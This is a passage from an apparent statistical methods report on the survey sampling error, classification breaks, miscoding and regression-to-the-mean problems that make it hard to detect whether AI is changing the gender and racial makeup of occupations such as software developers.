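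In the CPS, the overlap between consecutive years produces a correlation of up to about 0.5, but it lasts only a year instead of fading gradually as in the atmospheric model. The correction is therefore smaller and lengthens the CPS detection times by at most about a quarter. A change of half a point a year would take up to about 10 years to detect for developers and 18 for programmers. A change of 0.2 points a year would take up to about 19 and 34 years, respectively.

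In practice the correlation is probably lower than the expected 0.5. The programmer shares from 2010 to 2025 have a year-to-year correlation of −0.1. One likely reason is that the survey may count someone as a programmer one year and a software developer the next, so the two samples of programmers have fewer people in common than the two samples of households. However, sixteen figures are too few to be sure. Weatherhead and colleagues note that a few years of monthly data are enough to estimate the size of the errors fairly well, but that estimating their autocorrelation takes much longer. By their formula, the required time is uncertain by about a third when there are sixteen observations with no apparent autocorrelation, so an estimate of 15 years could mean anything from 11 to 21.

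The ACS has no such overlap, but swings in the economy can have a similar effect. In the recession that began in 2008, men's employment fell more than women's and then recovered more strongly, so the ratio of women's to men's employment rose and fell over several years. A similar swing within an occupation would move the true share away from its trend for a while. In the CPS, two points of sampling error can easily hide such swings. In the ACS, sampling error for developers is only about a third of a point, so the swings could account for most of the noise. The ACS times in the table are therefore the most optimistic.

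Using a longer earlier period can shorten the wait. With 20 years of earlier CPS data, a change of half a percentage point a year among developers would take 6.8 further years to detect instead of 8.4. This holds only if the old trend was linear for all 20 years, which the history of occupations gives little reason to expect.

### The long decline in occupational segregation

Researchers usually measure how differently men and women spread across occupations with the *index of dissimilarity*,

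$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{W_i}{W} - \frac{M_i}{M}\right|$$

where $W_i$ and $M_i$ are the numbers of women and men in occupation $i$, and $W$ and $M$ are the totals. The index is 0 if both groups have the same distribution and 1 if no occupation contains both. It equals the fraction of women, or of men, who would have to change occupation to make the two distributions the same.

In the United States the index fell quickly after 1970 and then more slowly. *Progress toward gender equality in the United States has slowed or stalled* (England, Levine and Mishel, 2020) describes this pattern across several measures of gender inequality. *Has the Gender Revolution Stalled?* (England, Privalko and Levine, 2020) gives the figures for occupations, calculated from the census and ACS records of 25 million workers in 77 occupational groups. The index fell by 0.12 in the twenty years after 1970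 but by only 0.05 in the 26 years after 1990, so the yearly rate of decline dropped by two-thirds. Part of the early change accompanied a one-time rise in the employment rate of women aged 25 to 54, from 48% in 1970 to 75% in 2000, a level it has not exceeded since.

Estimates differ on whether the decline in gender segregation continued after 2000. In *The intergenerational sources of the U-turn in gender segregation*, Zhu and Grusky (2022) find that it stopped around the turn of the century and showed no sign of resuming. They used the General Social Survey, with 44,640 workers over 46 years, or fewer than a thousand a year. A survey of that size could easily miss a slow decline. In *The Limits of Educational Attainment in Mitigating Occupational Segregation*, Jardina, Blair and colleagues (2023) used census and ACS records covering more than 400 occupations. Their index of segregation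 between women and men falls from 0.585 in 1980 to 0.524 in 1990, 0.515 in 2000, 0.505 in 2010 and 0.483 in 2019, a faster decline in the 2010s than in either of the previous two decades. The larger census and ACS samples deserve more weight, so segregation seems to have been declining slowly before generative AI rather than holding steady. *Gender Inequality in the Labor Market* (2025) judges that progress is unlikely to resume without new policies.

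The trend also differs between groups of workers. Pew Research Center's *Among young U.S. workers without a college degree* puts the 2023 index at 0.41 for young workers with a four-year degree and 0.55 for those without. Since 2000, segregation has declined more among young women without a degree, a reversal of the earlier pattern. *Gender Divergence in Sectors of Work* (Alon, Coskun and Olmstead-Rumsey, 2025) reports that among workers aged 25 to 35, segregation by occupation fell by 15% from 1975 to 2019, while segregation by sector (such as construction, health or information) rose by 7%, mostly after 2000. The information sector went from 56% to 62% male. An analyst studying AI's effects by sector would therefore start from a trend opposite to the one for occupations.

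None of these indexes gives the trend for a single occupation. Lippa, Preston and Penner (2014), in *Women's Representation in 60 Occupations from 1972 to 2010*, found that women increasingly entered high-status occupations, while their share of technical fields and skilled trades stayed low and fairly stable. Women's share of programmers even fell, by about five points, while most measures of national segregation were flat or declining.

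Occupational segregation by race has a different history. According to Jardina and colleagues, the index for Black and white workers fell from 0.306 in 1980 to 0.270 in 1990, barely moved for twenty years, and then rose from 0.259 in 2010 to 0.276 in 2019. They cite much faster declines from 1960 to 1980, of 31 points on the 100-point scale between Black and white women and 11 points between Black and white men. Equitable Growth's *Four graphs on U.S. occupational segregation by race, ethnicity, and gender* likewise describes large gains by Black women from the 1940s to the 1980s and a slight reversal around 2000.

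Here too the recent trend depends on education. Among workers without a bachelor's degree, the Black–white index rose from 0.249 in 2000 to 0.278 in 2019, but among graduates it rose only from 0.217 to 0.221. Most software developers are graduates, so the graduate series is probably the better guide for them. If the Black share of developers stopped rising in the late 2020s, that could easily be part of a stall that began decades ago.

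### Why a straight line is a poor forecast

An analyst in 1990 who extended the 1970–1990 decline in gender segregation forward would have expected the index to fall by another 0.16 by 2016, but it fell by 0.05. The shortfall of 0.11 is about twice the actual decline, and the analyst could have blamed it on anything that spread during those years, such as the personal computer or the web.

An occupation's makeup can also change abruptly for reasons unrelated to AI. Pan (2015) studied *tipping* in *Gender Segregation in Occupations*. Tipping occurs when men leave an occupation, or stop entering it, once women's share passes a threshold. Between 1940 and 1990, the growth of men's employment relative to women's dropped sharply at thresholds that ranged from 25% to 45% women in white-collar occupations and from 13% to 30% in blue-collar ones.

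Pan explains the pattern with a model in which men want higher pay to work in an occupation as women's share of it rises. At first, each increase in the number of women willing to do the job raises their share slightly. Eventually, the wage men ask for rises faster than the occupation can accommodate. Past that point no stable mix exists, and the occupation keeps losing men until it is almost entirely female. Women's share therefore follows an S-shaped path, with a long period of slow change, a rapid shift and another slow period. An earlier draft of *Gender Segregation in Occupations* (Pan 2010) shows this shape for bank tellers and several other occupations. A line fitted to the first slow period would badly underestimate the rapid shift that followed.

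It is less clear how much tipping matters today. The draft places the white-collar thresholds at 30% to 60% instead of the published 25% to 45%, which suggests that they depend on the method and the period. Pan also acknowledges that other changes could explain the pattern from 1960 to 1980, such as employers reorganizing work in a way that suited women better, and finds some evidence that tipping has become less important since the 1970s. Programmers were 26% women in 2000, inside the published range, but that share then fell. Still, an occupation near a threshold could change quickly without AI, and software developers, at 20.3% women, are not far below the published range.

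The pandemic caused a different kind of break. The number of women working full time all year fell 3.4% between 2019 and 2021, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Men Continued to Outnumber and Outearn Women Among Full-Time, Year-Round Workers* (2023). Some of the movement between jobs lasted much longer. IWPR's *Women at Work* (2025) reports that transportation and warehousing had 264,000 more women on payrolls in January 2025 than five years earlier, while retail had 227,000 fewer. It also reports that occupational gender segregation got worse. These shifts came just before AI chatbots, so the last years of any recent baseline are unusual, and a gradual return to normal after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

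The atmospheric work offers a partial remedy, because ozone records contain similar breaks when instruments are replaced. Weatherhead and colleagues add a step of unknown size to the model at a known date and estimate it along with the slope. This makes the slope estimate less precise. If the step falls halfway through the record, the standard error of the slope doubles and the time to detection grows by more than half. For a baseline from 2010 to 2022 with a step in 2020, the standard error grows by roughly 46%. The model also assumes that the step is permanent. Weatherhead and colleagues warn that this assumption would be wrong for a volcanic eruption, whose effect decays, and the pandemic seems to have had both permanent and temporary effects.

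Leaving out a real step is worse, because it produces a false slope. If a share shifts by $s$ points after a fraction $\tau$ of $n$ years, the fitted trend is off by about $6s\tau(1-\tau)/n$ points a year. This matters for the programmer series, where the result depends heavily on the first year included. The table shows straight lines fitted to three possible baselines, each ending in 2022, and extended to 2025, when the actual share was 19.0%.

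| Baseline | Slope, points a year | Predicted share, 2025 | Actual minus predicted, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2022 | −0.29 | 19.0% | 0.0 |
| 2010–2022 | −0.10 | 20.6% | −1.6 |
| 2017–2022 | +0.08 | 21.3% | −2.2 |

The trend estimated from the longest baseline accounts for the entire fall in women's share since 2022, leaving none to attribute to AI. With the shortest baseline, women's share is 2.2 points lower than expected. None of the gaps is larger than its standard error, so no baseline yields a detectable change, but someone with a strong prior view could choose a baseline that seems to support it.

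The perfect forecast in the first row is also misleading, because the line fits 2025 by treating the drop of 2008 and 2009 as a steady decline that was still going on. Women's share was about 4.6 points lower in 2010–2022 than in 2000–2007. A single drop of that size, a little over a third of the way through the record, would by itself produce a false slope of 0.28 points a year, almost exactly the slope in the table. The 2010–2022 baseline avoids that mistake, but it leaves out ten years of data and has the pandemic at its end. An analyst can reasonably prefer it, but should commit to it before looking at the later figures and also publish the results for the alternatives.

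## Changes and errors in how jobs and people are classified

When a statistical agency changes its list of occupations, codes job descriptions differently or rewords the question about race, its figures before and after the change no longer measure the same thing. The recorded share of women or of a racial group in an occupation can then jump even though nobody has changed jobs. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the new rules apply to everyone in it.

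### When the list of occupations changes

Suppose a revision moved a tenth of computer systems analysts, or 56,900 people, into the code for software developers. Analysts are 44.0% women and developers 20.3%, so women's share of developers would immediately rise to 20.9%. In general, if a fraction $m$ of the people under the revised code were moved there from another code, women's share shifts by $m(q-p)$, where $q$ is women's share of the people moved and $p$ is their share of the people already there.

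The CPS has switched to a new list of occupations three times since 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes the first two changes in *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*. The list introduced in January 2003 differed so much from the old one that BLS recoded the data for 2000 to 2002, which let the new series begin in 2000. In January 2011, BLS added dozens of occupations and redrew the boundaries of many others, sometimes without changing their titles, but did not recode the earlier data. The CPS adopted the third new list in January 2020.

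The series for computer programmers therefore crosses two breaks. Neither can explain the drop in women's share in 2008 and 2009, because the data for 2000 to 2010 all use one occupation list. The baseline that begins in 2017 is harder to defend because the new occupation list and the pandemic both came in 2020, and yearly data can't separate their effects.

The next break in the CPS occupation codes will probably fall between 2029 and 2031. The codes are based on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and the CPS adopted the 2000, 2010 and 2018 versions one to three years after the year in their names. BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* gives a tentative schedule for the next version, with the final structure due in 2027 and agencies starting to use it in 2028. An interagency committee must first publish its recommendations, for which the schedule gives no date. The committee was still reviewing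 comments in September 2025, according to BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The survey would need data through 2031 to detect a half-point-a-year change of slope among developers, so the codes could well change before then.

Britain is on a similar schedule. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) consulted users from February to May 2026 and plans to revise its classification between autumn 2026 and spring 2029. ONS (2026) acknowledges that a new framework makes comparison over time harder. It intends to create new groups for job titles that have grown a lot and to merge groups that have shrunk a lot. If AI causes some occupations to grow or shrink a lot, those occupations are the most likely to lose their comparable series.

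### Crosswalks and the problem of a single conversion factor

To connect data from before and after a break, analysts use a *crosswalk*, a table that converts codes from one version of a classification to another. An agency builds one by double coding, which means taking written job descriptions it has already coded under the old list and coding them again under the new one. For the change from the 1990 to the 2000 list, the Census Bureau double-coded the jobs of 146,686 people from the 1990 census (Pollard 2019, *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS*). The results are conversion factors, the percentages of people in each old occupation who belong in each new one.

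The Census Bureau calculated one set of factors for men and women together. Blau, Brummund and Liu (2012), in *Trends in Occupational Segregation by Gender 1970–2009*, illustrate the trouble this causes with the old occupation "maids and housemen":

| New occupation | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 92.6% | 59.1% | 87.0% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 3.6% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

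These percentages imply that 83% of the old group were women. Women made up about 89% of the people who belonged with the housekeeping cleaners and 37% of those who belonged with the janitors. An analyst who applies the "everyone" column to both sexes will assume that women make up 83% of both groups, and so will understate the share of women among the housekeeping cleaners and overstate it among the janitors.

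Blau and colleagues built a crosswalk with separate factors for men and women, which was possible because BLS had coded the CPS records for 2000 to 2002 under both occupation lists. Pooling 36 months and counting each person only once a year gave them 534,958 records. For an occupation with five or fewer men, or five or fewer women, they used the factor for men and women combined.

They then compared the crosswalks using the index of dissimilarity, which they scaled from 0 to 100. Calculated directly from the new codes, the index for 2000 was 52.5. The Census Bureau's single factors gave 48.6, and the sex-specific factors gave 52.5. That near-perfect match is partly to be expected, since the test used the same records from which the sex-specific factors were made. But a single set of factors made from those records gave 46.4, the least accurate result, so the error came from ignoring sex.

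An error of four points is larger than the change the index was meant to measure. With sex-specific factors, segregation fell by 2.1 points during the 1990s. With the Census Bureau's factors, it appeared to rise by 1.5 points, because those factors lowered the 1990 figure but did not change the 2000 figure.

A sex-specific crosswalk does not solve the same problem for race. Black and white workers under one old code may also belong under different new codes, and factors for each race would rest on far fewer people. The 534,958 records average about 1,070 per old occupation. An occupation of average size whose workers are 6% Black would have about 65 Black workers to divide among all the new codes. Even for total employment, BLS says that series converted with its factors show a general trend and are unlikely to be useful for measuring actual change.

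### Two coding failures

The new CPS list of January 2020 came with a programming error. The Census Bureau's *CPS Basic JAN20-JUL20 Series Re-release* says the bureau had added a check comparing a person's occupation with their education. For example, the check would reclassify someone who reported being a physician but had no bachelor's degree into a medical job that did not require a professional degree. The check was faulty, and it affected the data for every month from January to July.

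In *CPS occupation code change in 2020*, a thread on the IPUMS user forum, a researcher reported that the estimated number of physicians and surgeons had dropped from 1.1 or 1.2 million a month to about 630,000. IPUMS staff then linked the records of people interviewed in both December 2019 and January 2020. Fewer than half of those coded as physicians in December had a January code consistent with the crosswalk, and many were now coded as physician assistants or medical technicians. The researcher found that the reassigned physicians all reported a professional degree, so the check had apparently reassigned the people it was meant to leave unchanged.

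BLS published corrected figures on September 23, 2020. According to BLS's *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020*, the correction changed monthly employment among healthcare practitioners and technicians by no more than 0.3%, because most of the misclassified doctors were still counted in that broad group. An analyst who checked only the broad groups would have missed an error that halved an occupation. The largest percentage change was in life, physical and social science, where the correction raised April employment by 67,000, or 4.2%. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations changed by at most 0.1%, although that total could hide shifts between occupations such as programmers and developers. BLS's *Corrections to supplemental data measuring the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* records another correction, four years later, to some tables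 on the pandemic's effects in May 2020.

Misclassifying physicians as physician assistants needn't change women's share of physicians much, as long as the error removes men and women at the same rate. It would change women's share of physician assistants more, because the error suddenly added a large number of doctors to that much smaller occupation.

A longer-lasting failure in Britain began in January 2021, when the ONS moved its surveys to a new classification and the coding process started to mishandle the extra details that separate similar jobs. ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* gives the example of two index entries for a financial accountant at a coal mine that differ only in the word "qualified" but lead to codes in different parts of the classification. The ONS announced the problem in July 2022. It judged that 209 of the 412 detailed occupations were potentially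 highly affected, meaning that the missing details could have mattered for more than half of the cases in each. Another 90 were moderately affected. Most individual answers probably still had the right code.

ONS analysts measured the error using the survey's repeat interviews. They selected people who had been in the same job for at least a year and were interviewed both in October to December 2020, under the old codes, and in January to March 2021, under the new ones. Some had changed major group, the broadest level of the classification, because the new classification put their job elsewhere. The analysts excluded these people and attributed the remaining moves between major groups to miscoding. The net effect was small, ranging from −0.2% for associate professionals to +0.3% for professionals.

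The ONS also compared workers in the highly affected occupations with all workers, found almost the same pattern by sex and ethnicity, and concluded that there should be no overall bias. This is reassuring for national totals but is weak evidence about any one occupation. If miscoding moved men from one job into another and women the opposite way, both jobs would have the wrong gender share while the combined makeup of the affected codes stayed the same. Only recoding the data could show whether this happened. The ONS scheduled the corrected data for May 2023, postponed them twice and set their release for July 11, two and a half years after the error began (ONS, 2023). According to an earlier ONS statement, the error did not affect the 2021 census.

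### Everyday miscoding

Some occupation codes are also wrong in ordinary years. Pollard reports that when the Census Bureau made its 1990-to-2000 crosswalk, it reviewed suspicious combinations of old and new codes and corrected or removed more than 5,300 records, or 3.6% of the sample. The true error rate was probably higher, because a programmer coded as a developer was unlikely to look suspicious.

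Suppose that women's share of developers is truly 20% and that the coding is at first perfect. Then the coding process changes, and 5% of the people it labels as developers really do a job that is half female. The published share becomes

$$0.95 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 21.5\%$$

a rise of 1.5 points with no change in who develops software. The ACS, with a standard error of 0.35 points a year for this occupation, would report a statistically significant increase more than four times in five.

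Miscoding that stays constant doesn't create a false change, but it makes real changes look smaller. Suppose that in every survey, a fifth of the people coded as developers actually work in another job whose makeup is stable. A true fall of one percentage point in a group's share of developers will then appear as a fall of 0.8 points. To detect that fall as reliably as with perfect coding, the survey would need 56% more people.

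Both effects, and one more, appear in the formula for the change in the published share $O$:

$$\Delta O = (1-\bar m)\,\Delta p + \bar m\,\Delta q + (\bar q - \bar p)\,\Delta m$$

Here $p$ is women's share among the true developers, $q$ is their share among the people wrongly coded as developers, $m$ is the fraction wrongly coded, and a bar again marks the average of the before and after values. The middle term is the additional effect, in which a change in the other job's makeup alters the figures for developers.

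The last term causes the most distortion, because $q$ and $p$ can be far apart. Suppose the error rate $m$ rises from 10% to 12% while women's true share falls from 20% to 19%, and the other job stays half female. The published share then falls only from 23.0% to 22.7%, so misclassification hides nearly three-quarters of the decline.

Error rates change over time. One rough indication is how often surveys use *imputation*, which means filling in a missing occupation with an estimated one. Blau and colleagues found imputed occupations for between 4.0% and 11.4% of people in the census and ACS, depending on the year, compared with less than 3% in their CPS data. Coding methods can also change while the list of occupations stays the same, as in 2012, when the ACS began using software for part of the clerks' work. People may also start to describe their jobs differently. If developers begin to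 call themselves AI engineers, a larger share of them could be given the wrong code until the coding index is updated.

Automated coding could also make the published figures change less than the workforce does. The Census Bureau's process takes a person's sex into account, so a model trained on old records could follow past patterns and code a woman who gives a vague answer as a web designer and a man who gives the same answer as a software developer. The size of this effect depends on how many answers are vague enough for sex to decide the code.

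### Changes in how surveys record race

The measured racial makeup of an occupation depends on the boxes a form offers. In 2015 the Census Bureau tested a "Middle Eastern or North African" box. It was chosen by 76% of the respondents whom the bureau considered part of that group, according to Pew Research Center's *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (2026). The figure was 99% for people of Yemeni origin, 69% for those of Lebanese origin and 39% for those of Israeli origin. Without such a box, federal statistics count people with these origins as white.

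Suppose an occupation is 60% white by the present definition, and 2% of its workers are from this group. If 76% of that 2% checked only the new box, the white share would fall by 1.5 points. In an occupation the size of software development, the ACS can reliably detect a change in the white share of about 1.7 points, so the new box alone could produce a change almost large enough to detect.

The 2020 census had no box for Middle Eastern or North African origin, but people who checked "white" could write in their origin, with "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" among the examples. The Census Bureau counted 3.5 million people in this group from those answers. Pew Research Center considers this too low because it leaves out people who wrote nothing. The form also asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, and very large numbers of Hispanic respondents answered "some other race", according to census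 officials in AP's *Census ready to study combining race, ethnicity questions* (2022). A person's recorded race can thus depend on how the form asks about it, so comparing an occupation before and after a new form mixes changes in the form with changes in the workforce.

In 2024 the White House budget office approved a larger change, which was supposed to replace the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Its boxes include "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African". Someone who now reports being Hispanic in one question and Black in the other could check only "Hispanic or Latino", which would lower the measured Black share of their occupation.

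The new question may never come into use. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt it. The Trump administration extended that deadline by six months in September 2025, and in December the chief statistician of the United States said the administration was reviewing the standards themselves (NPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025)). In a filing dated May 11, 2026, the Census Bureau stated that the 2027 ACS would keep the 1997 standards (Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*). That September the administration proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census altogether (Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026)). Civil rights groups and many researchers object to these reversals because they would lose more accurate data.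 But keeping the old question in the ACS avoids a break in the data for tracking an occupation through 2027.

### New population totals

Survey agencies adjust their weights to match population totals, known as *population controls*. These totals also change, and the CPS gets new ones each year. If new controls raise the weight of every woman by 1% relative to every man, women's share $p$ of an occupation rises by about $p(1-p)$ times 1%. For software developers that is 0.16 points. A 5% increase in the weight of Black workers would raise their share of developers by about 0.26 points. Both changes are well below what either US survey can detect in a single occupation, but several adjustments in the same direction could add up to a false trend.

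Employment levels and rates are more sensitive to new population totals. When the ONS introduced new totals, its estimate of the British employment rate for one period fell from 75.7% to 75.0%, while the unemployment rate stayed at 3.9%, Personnel Today reported. The ONS applied the new weights only as far back as July 2022, so EngineeringUK, which tracks the engineering workforce, had no consistently weighted data for the whole of that year, the last before ChatGPT came into wide use.

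### Moving the CPS online

Letting households answer the CPS over the internet could introduce a *mode effect*, a difference in answers caused by how people give them. Someone who types "I work in computers" into a web form may not add the detail that an interviewer could ask for. The internet option may also draw responses from people who would not otherwise take part, such as developers who never answer the phone.

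A 2025 field test included 8,000 new households or individuals and 8,000 who had recently finished their time in the survey. It tested the web form and its logistics, but was too small and not designed to measure mode effects. To measure them, the Bureau of Labor Statistics proposes to run its separate sample of about 40,000 eligible households as a parallel survey for about 18 months. The whole plan would cost around $60 million a year. The agency also ran an 18-month parallel survey, of 12,000 households, before the 1994 redesign.

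Two months of data from the proposed parallel survey would be enough to detect a 0.25-point difference in the unemployment rate. But with the same response rate and rotation as the official CPS, the survey would reach only about 430 software developers a month. A full year of both surveys would detect a mode effect on women's share of developers only if it were about 3.9 points or more. Eighteen months would lower that threshold only to about 3.7 points, because many of the added interviews would be with the same people. The test could therefore show no effect of the web form on the unemployment rate and still miss a two-point effect on women's share of developers.

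A gradual switch from interviews to online answers would make a difference between the two modes look like a trend. Suppose that online answers put women's share two points higher than interviews do, and that half of all households move online over five years. The published share would rise by one point, or 0.2 points a year. An analyst could check for this by comparing online and interviewed households each year, but households choose their own mode, so any gap might also reflect real differences between the two groups.

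Britain's ONS is already running its Labour Force Survey alongside a replacement, which one of its officials describes as complex and resource-intensive (HRreview's *Jobs data reliability questioned after ONS survey mistake*).

### Ways to bridge a break

Double coding, which classifies the same people under both the old and new systems, is the best remedy when an agency still has the written job descriptions. Because both results come from the same people, the error from sampling too many or too few women largely cancels out. In the example with a 1.5-point rise, double-coding a year of CPS developers would measure the break with a standard error of about 0.3 points. Comparing one year before the change with one year after would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, and it would also count any real change in the share of women as part of the break.

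The method depends on the statistical agency, since outsiders rarely see the job descriptions. Blau and colleagues could not calculate sex-specific conversion factors from the Census Bureau's double-coded sample, because the bureau no longer had the data and had never broken them down by sex. An agency with enough resources can revise its past data, as Statistics Canada did when it adopted its 2021 classification and converted its labor force series back to 1987.

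If nobody has double-coded the data, analysts can use an overlap sample of people interviewed both before and after the change. Three-quarters of the households in one month's CPS are also in the next month's, which is how the IPUMS staff could trace the missing physicians. Some moves between codes will be real job changes, and others will come from a spouse describing the same job in different words. Restricting the sample to people who stayed in their job, as the ONS did, removes most of the real moves but also excludes recent entrants. AI-written advice or AI screening would affect these entrants first, and they may have the newest job titles and the least reliable codes.

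A third approach is to merge occupations until no revision moves people between groups, but this loses detail. Blau and colleagues note that an earlier study that used this approach for 1950 to 2000 had only 165 occupations, compared with 505 in the 2000 list. Pollard sorted all jobs into at most 50 groups, and the revisions still split some old categories between groups. About a quarter of the people under the old industry code for gas and steam supply belonged in transportation under the new rules, but Pollard had to put them in utilities with the majority.

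Groups with similar names can also contain different jobs. Before 2003, the CPS had a group called "farming, forestry and fishing", which contained many more jobs than the later group called "farming, fishing, and forestry".

Merging occupation codes also makes it harder to tell a change in one occupation's gender or racial makeup from a change in the relative sizes of the occupations in the group. An analyst who merges codes to avoid a classification break therefore has to check the size of each occupation in the group, which requires the same codes the merger was meant to avoid.

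## Combining many occupations in one test

If AI outputs reinforce existing imbalances, the effect should appear in many occupations at once, with the share of women falling where it is already low and rising where it is already high. A shift of 0.3 percentage points is far too small to detect among software developers alone. But if 500 occupations all moved slightly further from balance, an analyst might detect the pattern by testing them together, because the sampling errors of different occupations largely cancel out.

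### The slope that a feedback loop predicts

The simplest pooled test is a regression of the change in women's share on the starting share:

$$\Delta s_i = a + b\,d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the change in women's share of occupation $i$ over, say, five years, $d_i$ is the starting share minus 50, $a$ is the change common to all occupations, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including sampling error. Suppose a feedback loop lowers women's share from 20% to 19.7% in one occupation and raises it from 80% to 80.3% in another. Each occupation started 30 percentage points from an even split and moved 0.3 points further away, so the slope $b$ is 0.3/30, or +0.01. The slope is zero if nothing changes and negative if occupations are becoming more balanced.

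The standard error of $b$ is roughly the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$ divided by the standard deviation of the starting shares and by the square root of the number of occupations. Suppose the starting shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the ACS measures each of 500 occupations as precisely as it measures programmers. If sampling were the only source of error, the minimum detectable slope would be about 0.005. That is equivalent to 0.14 points in an occupation that is 20% female, compared with a minimum of 3.2 points for programmers alone. But shares also change for reasons specific to each occupation. If those changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the minimum detectable slope doubles to about 0.01, which is just small enough to detect the 0.3-point loop.

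The published CPS tables support a much weaker test. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a study of AI exposure and working conditions, Yu (2026) could match only 244 of 754 occupations to CPS figures with complete data on sex and race. With 244 occupations and a standard error of 2 points in each year, the minimum detectable slope would be 0.017, or a change of half a point in an occupation that is 20% female, even if sampling were the only source of error.

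The slope without AI is probably not zero, because occupational segregation by gender was already declining slowly before generative AI. If every occupation moves toward the average by the same proportion, and occupations keep their relative sizes, the index of dissimilarity falls by that proportion too. The index fell from 0.505 in 2010 to 0.483 in 2019, which would correspond to a slope of about −0.024 over five years. Adding a loop of +0.01 would give −0.014, and an analyst looking for a positive slope would wrongly conclude there was no loop. The slope therefore has to be compared with the slope in an earlier period, or between occupations.

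To compare occupations, the analyst adds a score for *AI exposure*, meaning how far an occupation's tasks could be, or are being, done with AI:

$$\Delta s_i = a + b\,d_i + c\,X_i + g\,d_i X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If the score $X_i$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the interaction coefficient $g$ is the amount by which the slope rises with each standard deviation of exposure. The hypotheses then predict different results:

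| Hypothesis | Slope $b$ | Interaction $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Zero | Zero |
| Segregation falls at the same rate everywhere | Negative | Zero |
| A loop affects all occupations alike | Higher than in earlier years | Zero |
| A loop is stronger where AI exposure is higher | Higher than in earlier years | Positive |
| AI cuts women's share in exposed occupations, whatever their makeup | Same as in earlier years | Zero, with $c$ negative |

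The interaction removes any trend that exposed and unexposed occupations share, but an interaction of zero does not rule out a loop that works through career advice. Exposure scores are based on an occupation's tasks, and a chatbot's advice could steer people toward or away from occupations where AI can do few of the tasks, such as plumbing and nursing.

### Regression to the mean

Sampling error in the starting share biases the slope downward. If the first survey happens to include too few women in an occupation, the next will probably show a rise in their share, and if it includes too many, a fall. Women's measured share will therefore tend to rise in mostly male occupations and fall in mostly female ones, even if no true share has changed.

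Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a change is always correlated with its starting value, usually negatively. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe how this correlation misled medical researchers. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, blood pressure fell more in patients who started with higher readings. This suggested that the drugs worked better for those patients, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

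If true shares stay constant, the expected slope is

$$-k = -\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard error of the starting share and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the true shares. With $\sigma_s$ at 30 points, a 2-point error gives a false slope of −0.004, and a 5-point error gives −0.027. In the CPS, a 5-point error is typical of an occupation with about 70,000 workers, a fifth of them women. If a loop with a slope of +0.01 were operating, the survey would show about +0.006 with the smaller error and −0.017 with the larger one. In the second case a real increase in segregation would look like a decline.

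Adding an interaction with AI exposure does not necessarily remove the bias. If the exposed occupations are large and have 2-point errors, while the unexposed ones are small and have 5-point errors, their false slopes differ by 0.023. The slope would then seem to rise with exposure, as it would with a loop, by more than twice the loop's effect in the example.

Chiolero and colleagues recommend correcting the bias with a method by Blomqvist, in which the corrected slope is $(b+k)/(1-k)$. It worked well in their simulations of children's body mass index, but it requires an accurate value for the error variance, which is hard to get for a single occupation. Suppose nothing has changed, the true error is 5 points, and the analyst assumes a design effect of 1.5 when it is really 1. The correction would then turn a false slope of −0.027 into a false slope of +0.014.

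A safer remedy is to take the starting share from a separate sample. An analyst could randomly split the households in the 2022 ACS into two halves, use one half for the starting share, and measure the change from the other half to 2027. Sampling error in the starting share is then unrelated to the measured change. It still pulls the slope toward zero, but only by the proportion $k$, so even with a 5-point error a slope of 0.0100 would shrink only to 0.0097. Measuring the change from half a sample reduces precision somewhat, but the analyst can recover part of the loss by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

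The starting share could also come from an earlier year, provided the two samples have no households in common, which in the CPS requires a gap of three years. Using an earlier year works less well when true shares change temporarily. If the pandemic raised women's share of an occupation in both 2020 and 2022, a later return to normal would still produce a misleading negative slope.

### Choosing an exposure score

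The exposure score also has errors. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven language models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. A task gets full credit if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes, and partial credit, by convention one half, if doing so would require additional software or image recognition. The size of the partial credit determines whether the index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the leading score from 2023, and the researchers argue that no data can settle what it should be.

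Exposure scores based on actual AI use depend on who the users are. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) repeatedly estimated the relationship between exposure and employment from 13.1 million ACS records, changing only the AI service that supplied the usage data. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. For women, the estimate was positive when the score came from businesses' use of Claude and negative with every other score. Scores from the same source also changed enough within fourteen months to move 42% of occupations to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

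Random errors in the score bias the interaction toward zero, which makes a real loop harder to find. The errors that Yin and Ogut describe are worse because they are related to the kind of work people do and can change the sign of a result. An analyst should choose the score before seeing the results, and report the results from alternative scores too.

### The dissimilarity index in small samples

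Instead of running a regression, an analyst could track the index of dissimilarity. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men work in two occupations. The first employs 80 of the women and 20 of the men, and the second employs the rest. The index is then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.80-0.20| + |0.20-0.80|\right) = 0.60$$

so 60 of the women would have to change occupation to match the men's distribution. If one woman moved to the first occupation and one man to the second, the index would rise to 0.62.

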